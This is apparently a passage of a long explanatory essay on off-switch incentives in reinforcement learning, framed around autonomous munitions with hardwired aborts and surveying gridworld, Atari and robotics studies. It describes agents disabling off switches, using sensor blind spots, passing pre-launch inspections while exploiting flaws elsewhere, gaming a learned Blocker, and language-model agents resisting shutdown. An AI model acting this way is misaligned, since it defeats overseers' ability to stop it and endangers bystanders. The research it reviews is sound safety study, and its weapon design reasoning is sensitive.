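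Suppose a strike is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, because there may be civilians near the target. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Waiting for the operator is worth 0.7, a gain of 0.6, because the operator stops every bad strike and allows every good one. Waiting is never worth less than acting if the human is rational, so a robot of this kind has no reason to disable the switch.

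An agent certain that the mission is good, with U equal to +1, gains nothing by deferring, because both terms are 1. If the operator wrongly stops even one good strike in twenty, deferring lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.05, so it does better by disabling the switch. The uncertain robot would still gain 0.08 by deferring if the operator made the wrong call 40 percent of the time on good and bad strikes alike. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a similar result for a human of limited rationality, finding that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

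A munition rewarded for its mission is in the same position as the certain agent, even if it is unsure what lies ahead. If its score counts hits, a strike that kills bystanders earns the same +1 as one that does not. Its rewards don't include the −2, so an operator who prevents that strike only takes away a hit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result of the off-switch game depends on an agent that already tries to serve the human's interests, and that building one is a hard open problem.

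Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes the general argument that an agent that treats its goal as settled always values a lower chance of being overridden, because from its point of view an override corrects nothing. Clark calls this value an incentive if the agent has a worthwhile way to lower the chance, and a regret otherwise. Hardwiring the abort makes the value of disabling it a regret, but the value of using the blind spot is still an incentive because the agent can act on it. In Clark's account, whether such an agent complies or evades depends on how the two options compare by the agent's own goal, which in the three-route example is 0.80 against 0.862.

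### What a trigger can tell an agent

An agent that did care about harm would have a reason to defer to a well-informed operator. It is less clear that it would have one to defer to a device. In the strike example, let x be the chance that the device fires when the strike would be bad and y the chance that it fires when the strike would be good. Compared with acting at once, deferring gains

0.6x − 0.7y

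A perfect operator has x = 1 and y = 0, which gives the 0.6 found above. A device that fires equally often in both cases loses 0.1x. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a stop of this kind to a lightning strike, which the robot has no reason to allow because it carries no information about U. In this example, the robot benefits from deferring to a device only if the device fires more than 7/6 times as often on bad strikes as on good ones.

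A fence set before launch reacts to the munition's position. If civilians walk up to a target inside the permitted area, the fence does nothing, whereas an operator watching the video might call off the strike. In that case x and y are both zero, so deferring to the fence gains nothing. If most bad strikes lie beyond the fence, x is high and y is low, so the fence is informative.

Even then, most of the information is available before take-off. The fence's position is evidence that the people who drew it did not want strikes beyond it. An agent trying to serve them could learn this from a map and stay inside. Once it knows the map and its own position, it learns nothing more when the abort fires. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for human overseers: if the AI observes everything the human does, there is an optimal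 joint policy in which it never waits for her.

A separate box with its own sensors, like NASA's Safeguard, can have information that the controller lacks. If the autopilot's satellite reading has drifted, the box may correctly detect that the aircraft has crossed the line. An agent that counted harm as a loss would have reason to keep such a box working, even if the box destroyed it, because a wasted munition is worth 0 and a bad strike −2. A mission-rewarded agent has no such reason, because the box's better information only gives it a higher p.

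Operators have blind spots too. Garber and colleagues show that acting without asking is sometimes an AI's best choice, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. In their example, an assistant is about to run code that deletes files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code was written for, and only the user knows which version is running. If the assistant always asks, their average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer, and runs the older code, whose worst failure is mild, without asking. A munition close to a target and an operator with a poor video link are also likely to know different things. Giving the operator more information doesn't always help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the AI deferred less because the human was better informed.

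### If the trigger matches the danger exactly

The best argument for the hardwired abort doesn't require the agent to care about harm. If the trigger fires on every dangerous flight and on no others, avoiding the trigger is the same as avoiding the danger. In the three-route example, p becomes 1 on both routes across forbidden ground, and their values fall to zero. The agent then flies the interior route solely to get the hit.

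*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. It starts with a constrained task, in which the agent must maximize reward while keeping its total cost within a budget. (For a fence, the budget is zero crossings.) It then replaces the constraint with a rule that ends the run as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and gives a fixed reward for ending that way. If that reward is low enough, the best policy in the new task is also the best policy in the constrained one. The proof covers only deterministic tasks of fixed length, so it doesn't apply when chance can cause a violation, as when a gust of wind blows a carefully flown drone over the fence.

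How low the reward must be depends on the task. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example in which every step costs 1, an unsafe end is one step away and the goal is two. The agent heads for the unsafe end until entering it costs more than 2. They derive a threshold for tasks with chance in them as well. Unless the lowest ordinary reward is lower still, it equals

(lowest reward − highest reward) × D / C

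where D is the longest time a run can be expected to take, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In rough air C is small, and the penalty has to be very large. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) likewise proves that some finite penalty is always enough under its assumptions, though for a short-sighted agent it can be enormous. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adds that training which also rewards some randomness in the choice of actions steers the policy away from states with few safe actions left. A munition trained like this would tend to keep some distance from the fence.

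In these theorems, the penalty applies to the unsafe state itself, whereas the munition is penalized only when the abort fires. In the blind spot, where p is 0.02, an extra penalty for each abort would have to exceed 3.12 times the value of a hit for the agent to choose the interior route. If p were 0.002, it would have to exceed 39 times that value. If p were zero, no penalty would be enough, so raising the penalty can make up for a sensor that misses some violations but not for one that misses all of them.

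Experiments in two papers support the argument when the trigger is exact, meaning that it measures the unwanted event itself. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and cut its future reward whenever it broke a limit, such as one on torque or contact force, with larger cuts for worse violations. On flat ground in simulation, the robot broke its torque limits 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a rival method, and earned more reward. A real robot using the trained policy then went up stairs and over obstacles. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports gains in both survival and reaching the goal on simulated navigation and walking tasks, where the only safety signal was that failure ended the run.

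Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried ending all future reward at any violation, as a self-destruct would. With more than 60 limits to respect, the robot trained this way learned nothing. They argue that an agent that loses all future reward whenever it crosses a limit gets no guidance on how to get back within it. An engineer could use their graded version in training and the all-or-nothing device only in the field.

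An exact trigger must also act in time. If a munition crosses the fence at 50 metres a second and its abort takes half a second to work, it can hit anything within 25 metres of the line and collect its full reward before the abort takes effect. Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this in training by reducing the reward for the step that breaks the constraint as well as for later steps.

This is easier to arrange in a simulator than in the air. The simulator knows the aircraft's true position, so it can end the run at the true boundary even if the real device must rely on a satellite reading. A policy trained this way and then frozen has learned to avoid the boundary and has never been rewarded for fooling the sensor. The field device can then be cruder, because it catches failures and plays no part in training. As with any frozen policy, retraining on real flights or planning in flight weakens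 the protection.

The protection also covers only dangers that somebody has put into the simulator. A boundary is easy to simulate, but a bystander who might be mistaken for a soldier is much harder.

Even an exact trigger determines only part of what the agent does. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that if a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids being stopped. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, a great many policies avoid being stopped, including useless ones. A fence is close to the second case because it rules out only flights that cross the line. The agent's choice among all other flights, including which vehicle the munition hits, depends on the mission reward alone.

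## Gridworld tests of off-switch avoidance

In the hypothetical three-route example, the munition gives up a little accuracy to avoid being stopped. Leike and colleagues used the small grid world with the tile and the button to test whether trained agents make a similar trade.

### The warehouse with a button

The grid represents a warehouse. The agent moves one cell at a time, earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A tile stops the agent half the time to keep it from colliding with workers in the corridor. The stop overrides every later move with a push against the wall, and the agent loses 1 point per step until the episode ends. A button in a dead end off the route disables the tile.

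On the map that Leike and colleagues released with their code, the goal is eight steps from the start, or twelve if the agent goes by way of the button. An agent that goes straight scores 42 if it gets through and −100 if it gets stuck, for an average of −29. Pressing the button guarantees 38, which is 67 points better. It would still raise the average score if the tile stopped the agent only 3 percent of the time. Much of this advantage comes from the step penalty, which continues after the agent is stopped. If the tile destroyed the agent at once, as a self-destruct would, pressing the button would raise the average score only when the chance of a stop was above about 9 percent.

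Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, wrote that the agent should always risk the tile and never learn to use the button. The program decides at random at the start of each episode whether the tile will stop the agent, and the hidden safety score reflects this aim by counting only the episodes in which it won't. In those episodes, going straight scores 42 and the detour to press the button scores 38. According to notes in the code, an agent that knew in advance whether the tile was live could press the button only when it was, and still get a perfect safety score. A munition test that counted only flights on which the abort was never going to fire would miss the same behaviour.

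In 2017 Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent agents: A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network. They trained each agent in 20 runs of a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight for the tile, as the proof for Q-learning predicts.

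Rainbow's indifference depended on two engineering choices. The researchers had to make the program learn from the action the tile forced (up) rather than the one the agent proposed (left). They also turned off multi-step returns, a common technique in which each update adds up the rewards from several real steps and estimates the rest. Three-step returns make Rainbow partly on-policy, and when it used them in another grid, it quickly learned to avoid a change to its own behaviour. Turning multi-step returns back on to speed up training might therefore also bring back the button-pressing.

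Rainbow did no better than A2C in two other grids, which are closer to gaming a trigger than the button grid is. In the first, the agent loses 30 points for taking a short cut while a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when. Both agents learned to take the short cut only when the supervisor was away. In the second, the reward depends on how many tomato plants look watered, and both agents learned to stand in a cell that made every plant look watered. Neither agent disabled anything in either grid. Rainbow's Q-learning gives no protection here because the supervisor's punishment and the false reading change the agent's reward instead of forcing an action.

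The released code also includes a map with no button, where the agent can go through the tile in six steps or around it in ten. This map is a better model of a hardwired abort because the agent can avoid the trigger but not disable it, but the paper's results are for the map with the button. According to a comment in the code, the agent should go through the tile even if it may be stopped. If the tile were instead meant to keep the agent out of an area, the designer would want it to take the detour.

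### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between on-policy and off-policy agents to the data each learns from. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation is not quite right.

They start from a Markov decision process and add one component, which gives a modified-action Markov decision process. The new component is a function

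P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary task the agent's choice always goes through, so P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s). Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme is another special case. The function can also depend on the whole policy, and not only on what the policy would do in the present state. It therefore covers an inspector who runs a munition's controller in a simulator before launch and grounds the munition if the controller misbehaves there.

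An agent can lose less reward to such interventions by steering towards states where the interventions are weaker. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive, and their examples are hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance. A munition that flew through a blind spot, or into a valley where the operator's signal cannot reach it, would be acting on the same incentive.

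An agent can also stay where it is and choose actions, or a form of policy, that don't trigger the intervention. The incentive to do this is an adversarial policy incentive. For example, a controller might propose a turn just short of the limit at which a safety device takes over, or a neural network might develop a harmful internal structure that looks harmless to an inspector.

Langlois and Everitt derive the two incentives from a causal diagram. P_A affects reward directly by changing which actions happen, and indirectly by changing the policy that training produces. If the two paths meet before the policy has affected any state, the agent can gain through its immediate action or the form of its policy. If they meet at a later state, it can gain by influencing which states it reaches. Neither incentive exists if training produces the same policy regardless of P_A.

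### Which learning objectives respond

Evolution strategies test many variants of a policy and favour the ones with the highest total reward, without examining individual steps. A variant benefits from any behaviour that raises its total, so this objective creates both incentives.

Q-learning produces neither, because its target does not contain P_A. Its solution is therefore the best policy for a world without interventions. Langlois and Everitt's proof extends the earlier result for interruptions to any P_A, including one that depends on the whole policy.

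Langlois and Everitt consider two versions of Sarsa, one of which, Virtual Sarsa, changes the update in the same way as Safe-Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores interventions, as Q-learning does, so being on-policy does not by itself make an agent avoid interruptions.

Empirical Sarsa keeps the ordinary update. It learns the value of future states with the interventions included, but it chooses its present action as if that action were certain to be carried out. This produces the state incentive without the policy incentive. Sometimes Empirical Sarsa has no stable solution. In one example, the override fires only if the policy always picks a certain action, so that action looks best until the policy always picks it, and then it looks bad.

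Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on another grid from Leike and colleagues. In the second grid, an agent heading for a gold coin can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, after which a random action replaces its chosen action nine times in ten. The whisky represents self-damage, such as a robot ruining its motors. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four cells by two and biased the random moves away from the coin to make learning easier.

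| Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the off switch and the damage correctly. An agent that ignores the off switch also ignores the damage, because both replace its actions. A weapon controller trained to be indifferent to its abort could therefore be equally indifferent to a manoeuvre that jams a control surface.

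The results match the theory, though Virtual Sarsa's behavior was less stable than the table suggests. Late in training, some of its runs switched back and forth between pressing the button and leaving it alone, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. The paper gives the number of runs on these two grids as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

The theory does not classify policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the interceptor's algorithm, and this is a bigger gap for weapons. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a single-step task where the executed action tends to be the one the policy gave the lowest probability. Its final average reward was −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for evolution strategies. They write that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from all the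 others, but leave an exact account to future work. So the main evidence from these grids about policy gradients and off switches is that A2C pressed the button.

### Passing the inspection

Langlois and Everitt designed another task, Simulation-Oversight, in which an agent can evade a supervisor's inspection without tampering with the supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the other. Doing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3, respectively. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

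Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw both there and in the simulation, and the supervisor kept catching them, for an average reward of −2.6. Both had behaved properly at the start, though only because of how the program broke ties, and training made them worse by their own measure. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploited the flaw there for an average reward of 0.6.

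Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which did the job properly in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Its average reward was 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that does the job properly in both. This policy fully games the trigger, because the abort stops firing while the misbehaviour it was meant to prevent continues. It would pass every pre-launch check of this kind. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms to find it.

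Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of munitions, where a controller that keeps triggering its abort is expensive but lets engineers see that something is wrong.

### A changed action or a changed state

Which action the program records can matter as much as which algorithm the designer chooses, because Q-learning is unaffected by an interruption only if the program records the executed action. Suppose the agent in the warehouse proposes to move left and the tile forces it up. Recording the move as up treats the interruption as a changed action. If the program instead records left, it treats the interruption as a change of state, the value of the straight route falls far below 38, and the agent has reason to press the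 button.

An engineer could make a Q-learning agent behave correctly in both gridworlds by recording the off switch as a changed action and the whisky as a change of state. The agent would then ignore the switch and avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that an intervention can be recast as a change of state only if it depends on nothing about the policy except what the policy does in the current state. A fence that responds to position and motion meets this condition, but a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator does not.

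Recording an abort as a changed action can work even when the abort ends the mission. In the Simulation-Oversight task, aborting ends the episode, yet Q-learning ignored the supervisor because the loss was attributed to the action "abort" rather than to the exploit that triggered it. The earlier calculations treated self-destruction as a change of state, which is the natural choice when the controller has no self-destruct command. But engineers could add that command to the simulated controller and record every abort as if the controller had issued it.

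In the three-route example, this would change the agent's choice. When the abort is recorded as a change of state, the agent uses the blind spot, and 98 of every 100 flights complete the dangerous crossing. Recording it as a changed action returns the routes' values to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.88, the same as without any abort. A Q-learner then has no reason to seek out the blind spot and takes the direct route, where the abort destroys 30 of every 100 munitions and the other 70 complete the crossing.

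With a perfect sensor, recording a change of state works better. An agent that learned from a change of state would stay inside the fence, while one that learned from a changed action would fly at the fence and be destroyed every time. Recording a change of state therefore suits an abort that matches the danger closely, while recording a changed action suits one with gaps, if the engineers can accept the losses and will act on them.

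The simulated abort would have to fail occasionally, as in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, so that Q-learning can estimate the value of an uninterrupted crossing. Langlois and Everitt warn that the usual random exploration does not guarantee that the agent tries every action when something else decides which actions take effect.

Conrad and colleagues, who extended the modified-action model to drones with incomplete information, used a version of PPO that excluded overridden steps from the direct policy update. The policy was therefore not reinforced or penalized directly for actions it proposed but did not carry out. They still used those steps to train the part of the network that predicts future reward. Actions just before a takeover can therefore still gain or lose credit for what follows it, so the policy might learn something like Empirical Sarsa's steering. Training could not reveal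 such steering because the overrides came at random times, and overrides triggered by nearby traffic appeared only in the tests afterwards.

### From grid cells to munitions

All these environments are tiny. Leike and colleagues' grids are at most ten cells by ten, and the Simulation-Oversight task has three states. Three of Langlois and Everitt's algorithms store a separate value for each state and action, like the learners in the earlier proofs, and their evolution strategy stores its policy the same way. A2C and Rainbow use small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

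The other big difference is that the off-switch grid has a button the agent can press, while a hardwired abort does not. A2C's result shows that a trained agent will take a longer route to avoid being stopped, but not that it would have found a subtler way without the button. The grid has no faulty sensor to exploit, and its off-switch tile is always in the same place.

Even avoidance that an agent learns on one map may fail on another. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, A2C and Rainbow learned to cross a bridge over lava. When the researchers then moved the bridge by one cell, both agents behaved erratically and sometimes ran straight into the lava. A munition trained against one simulated fence might similarly fail to avoid, or to exploit, a fence drawn somewhere else. Leike and colleagues caution that a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove that none exist.

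*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents built on language models keep working after an authorised request to stop, citing unfinished work. It also points to earlier experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) attributes most of that earlier resistance to one model out of thirteen. An agent built on a language model may know of an abort from its instructions, or from general reading about how weapons work, without having encountered one in training. Leaving the abort out of the simulator keeps a simple flight controller from learning to avoid it, but would not keep a language-model agent from taking it into account.

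## Experiments with emergency stops

Robotics researchers have tried emergency stops on harder tasks than these grids, usually to make training faster or safer rather than to look for evasion. Pronovost and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which a simulated craft must land gently. In one version, an emergency stop ended the run whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

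The hovering controller was useless, but it complied with the stop rather than gaming it, because a craft that stays in the air doesn't crash. The experiment still shows how little an agent may learn from a stop, and a variation on it shows how an agent can come to avoid stops that carry no penalty.

### Learning a task from stops alone

The controller learned by the method proposed in *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023). The agent loses 1 point for each step that leads to an intervention and scores 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. The method assumes that the overseer is more likely to intervene when the agent has just done something bad.

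Luo and colleagues tested that assumption with two kinds of simulated overseer. One usually intervened when the agent's action was clearly worse than an expert's, and the other intervened at random. On a scale where 100 is expert level, agents turning a pen in a robotic hand averaged 78 points with the first overseer and 35 with the second. Agents controlling a two-legged walker averaged 104 and 67. With a person intervening, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. So an agent can learn a whole task by avoiding stops, provided the stops are well chosen.

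The lander's stop rule was much cruder. It prohibited only fast descents near the ground, so the lander could comply by never going near the ground.

### How informative a stop rule is

Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by how it spends its time. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that this action triggers a stop. The policy's stop rate is then

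I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

Training that only minimises I(d) can end at any policy with the lowest possible stop rate. Call the set of these policies D. If r\* is the true reward for the task, which the learner never sees, the informativeness of the stop rule depends on

gap = max over d, d′ in D of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r\*(s, a)

The gap is the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies that avoid stops equally well. When the gap is small, the stop rule is informative, because any policy that avoids stops is nearly as good as the best of them. Suppose a good landing policy averages 0.4 points per step and a hovering policy averages 0. If neither is ever stopped, the gap is at least 0.4, and avoiding stops gives the learner no reason to prefer landing.

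RLIF also rewards some randomness in choosing actions. When that reward is small, RLIF picks the most random policy in D, which has no particular connection to the task. No other fixed method of choosing from D is always right either. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever D contains two policies that behave differently, the chosen policy is not the best one under some possible true reward.

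Stops by human overseers may be more informative than stops triggered by a threshold. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and intervened when it was failing or making too little progress. Someone following that practice would eventually have stopped the hovering lander, which a limit on descent speed would never have done.

### Starting from a policy that can nearly land

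Pronovost and colleagues propose a remedy called RIFT, which starts from an earlier policy, usually one that imitates demonstrations. It penalises stops as before and adds a small penalty for departing from the earlier policy. Among policies that avoid stops, the learner then favours those that resemble the demonstrations. An agent trained with RIFT landed under the descent-speed rule.

They also tested a stop rule based on how much worse an action was than the best one, and made it less reliable in several ways. These are the shares of successful landings:

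| Stop rule | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires at once | 62% | 99% |
| Fires 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Fires 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of violations | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of violations | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
| False alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures vary a lot between training runs, so only the large differences are informative. A late stop is harmful because the learner attributes it to whatever it was doing when the stop arrived. Missed violations do little harm to RIFT, but the misses in this test were random. A violation anywhere still carried some risk of a stop, so the agent could not find a place where violations were always missed.

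When RIFT's stop depended only on horizontal measurements, some of its landers crashed into the ground, which the rule did not cover. A munition whose abort trigger measures the wrong quantity could fail in the same way. Its log would contain no aborts, even though the agent had not tried to avoid them.

When Pronovost and colleagues extended the descent-speed rule to cover speeds that the expert itself used, RIFT flew more carefully and came in more slowly than any demonstration had. Some landers even circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. Designers would hope for this response to an abort, and it supports the optimistic view for triggers that measure the danger directly.

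### Termination and truncation

In all these experiments the run ended when the stop fired, but the learner could record that ending in two ways. Let e be 1 if the stop fired and 0 if not, and let V(s′) be the estimated value of the state the craft had reached. If the program records the stop as a termination, the learning target for that step is

−e

If it records a truncation, the target is

−e + γV(s′)

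If γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 10 points, a stop with a 1-point penalty has a target of −1 when the learner records it as a termination and 8.9 when it doesn't. Without the penalty, the targets are 0 and 9.9, so a learner that records terminations still loses 9.9 points by being stopped.

Pronovost and colleagues ran this test on Lunar Lander. They started from a working policy, set the penalty for stops to zero and recorded each stop as a termination. The policy had nothing new to learn and should have stayed the same, but it shifted to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. They attribute this to the future reward the policy lost when a run ended, which outweighed everything else in the objective. Their other experiments therefore use truncation.

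This is the most direct experimental evidence that ending a run can by itself teach an agent to avoid being stopped. It comes from one simulated task, where the avoidance made the agent perform worse but did not make it deceptive. Still, the agent had no mission reward to lose, only the value of carrying on as before, so a munition that predicts a hit would lose more by being stopped.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) notes that many designers also add an "alive bonus", a small reward for every step the run continues, to keep an agent from ending a run early to escape penalties. On a weapon with an abort, that bonus would directly reward the controller for not being stopped. The resulting bias towards long runs can also inflate test scores. *DERAIL* (2020) points out that an algorithm with this bias scores well wherever long runs are the goal, whether or not it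 has learned anything else.

Truncation is an incomplete solution for a munition. If the abort always works, the learner never observes what follows s′, so V(s′) is a guess by the neural network. (Orseau and Armstrong's proofs need interruptions that sometimes fail for much the same reason.) An agent that loses nothing by being stopped also has no incentive to stay inside the fence, so the designer must add a penalty and choose its size. In the three-route example, a truncated munition would fly the direct route if the penalty were below about 0.07 of a hit, use the blind spot, which truncation does not remove, if it were between 0.07 and 4, and stay inside the fence only if it were above 4.

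### When the task resumes after a stop

Honda and colleagues faced the same choice with their small racing car, which drives on after each crash. If L is the number of steps until the learned policy drives again and s′ is the state after recovery, the three rules they tried compare as follows:

| Treatment of a crash | Learning target | Test runs ending in a crash, on three simulated tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
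| Termination | r | 70%, 87%, 73% |
| Truncation, as if recovery were instant | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Recovery time counted | r + γᴸ max Q(s′, a′) | 3%, 30%, 33% |

Recovery took 38 steps on average on the first track, or just under two seconds. At a discount factor of 0.99, the third rule therefore keeps about two-thirds of the later value and loses the rest to the delay. Termination discards all of the later value, and the loss beyond what the delay causes grows as recovery gets faster, because a quicker recovery leaves more value to discard.

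Truncation helped the lander but was the worst choice for the car, probably because the car had a mission reward. The car earned points for speed, and under truncation a crash reduced its return only by the explicit penalty, so it drove too aggressively. The lander earned nothing by being stopped, and an earlier policy restrained it. A munition with a mission reward, trained with truncation and a small penalty, would resemble the car.

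The third rule accounts for only part of the car's results. Honda and colleagues combined it with a technique that keeps the value estimates stable by subtracting the average reward from the reward at every step. Without that technique, the car crashed in 50, 97 and 93 percent of runs, which was worse than with plain termination on two of the tracks. On a real track, the car averaged 2.0 metres a second with the full method and 1.4 with termination, with one training run each. Honda and colleagues leave failures that the car cannot recover from, which would include self-destruction, to future work.

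In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot continue in the same scene after a first collision, but recorded every collision as a termination in the training data. Any collision would count as a failure in use, and they didn't want later rewards to dilute the penalty. They also excluded the first collision-free step after each collision from the training data. Allowing two collisions per run raised the success rate from 93 to 96 percent in the training environment and from 74 to 80 percent in a new one.

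Engineers can therefore decide separately what happens in the simulator and what the learner records. They could let a simulated munition fly past the fence to gather experience there, and still record the crossing as the end of the episode. Or they could destroy it at the fence and record a truncation. The first choice teaches the controller to avoid the abort, and the second removes much of its incentive to do so.

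### What a mission reward would change

The hovering lander had no mission reward, so it provides limited evidence about weapons. A reward for landing should end the hovering, because policies that land would score highest among those that never trigger the stop. Pronovost and colleagues note that a designer can add such terms to the objective.

Earlier experiments support this expectation. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, combined a task reward with emergency stops that ended the run and all further reward. They allowed only states that an expert tended to visit and stopped the agent everywhere else. If the expert never enters a stopped state, the best policy under this rule earns at least as much as the expert does. If the expert sometimes does, the loss is at most

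H × Σ h(s)

where H is the length of a run, h(s) is the chance that the expert visits state s during one, and the sum covers the stopped states. With rewards of at most 1 per step, runs of 100 steps and a total chance of 0.01, the loss is at most 1 point out of a possible 100.

Ainsworth and colleagues made half of the states in a slippery grid trigger an emergency stop. Agents trained with the stops learned much faster and ended up only slightly worse than those trained without them. In a simulation of a running animal, many policies trained without stops flipped the animal onto its back and scooted along, while policies trained with stops ran properly and scored higher. Daneshmand and colleagues also found that their walking robots, which had a task reward and a recovery controller, matched or beat the final reward of robots trained with ordinary PPO.

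A stop rule based on the states an expert visited lets an agent stay at the starting point forever, because the expert was there too. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest making the allowed states depend on time, so that an agent still at the start after a few steps is stopped. Even without this change, a mission reward discourages sitting still.

But a mission reward also makes blind spots valuable. An agent with a target on the far side of a fence gains by crossing undetected, while an agent rewarded only for avoiding stops does just as well by staying at home. The stops that Ainsworth and colleagues used in these experiments had no blind spots to exploit, because they read the simulator's state directly.

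### A learned blocker and its blind spot

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an older experiment with both a mission reward and a fallible trigger. A person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over for the rest of training. The agent could not switch the Blocker off and was still rewarded for its game score.

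The catastrophe in Pong was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. Unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, while agents behind the Blocker caused none. The Pong Blocker worked even on an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level and score more points than it could on the next. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because the position was unusual. The death rate rose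 almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame |
| --- | --- |
| No oversight | 0.005 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

This is gaming in the full sense, because the Blocker stopped intervening while the deaths continued. The agent did not need to understand the Blocker. Through random exploration it found a place where the Blocker did not stop it from dying, and the extra points reinforced the behavior. The result applies best to tripwires that use a learned classifier, such as one that aborts when a camera detects civilians. A plain limit on position is more like the forbidden zone in Pong, where the trigger kept working, although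 a position reading can have faults that Pong's screen does not.

The Pong experiment also shows why an abort has to stay in place after training. After the agent had mastered the game, it still tried to enter the forbidden zone in about 1 percent of episodes. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.3 percent, and to zero if the agent always took its preferred action. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting the penalty once it stopped incurring it, and had to relearn it.

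Training a Blocker takes many examples of the danger, and collecting them takes longer when the danger is rare. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and one frame in 166 showed a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that an agent already trained to avoid the danger zone would have needed 110 days of supervision, because it would rarely have gone near the zone.

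Luo and colleagues later dropped the game score and made the intervention the only reward. This removes the motive for the Road Runner trick but leaves the agent dependent on well-timed stops. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that keeps learning alongside the policy it supervises, with human takeover as a backstop. Such an overseer might detect a new trick that a fixed Blocker would miss. On a weapon, though, it would lose the main advantage of a hardwired abort, which is that engineers can check the trigger once and rely on it to stay the same.

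## Experiments with deadlines

Although an agent cannot slow a timer, it can change how it uses the time available. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated agents trained with and without access to the time remaining.

A deadline makes the value of a situation depend on the time left. A munition one kilometre from its target is in a good position with a minute left but a hopeless one with a second left. If the agent's inputs leave out the time, it can't distinguish these two situations, and it learns some average of their values.

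### What agents do just before time runs out

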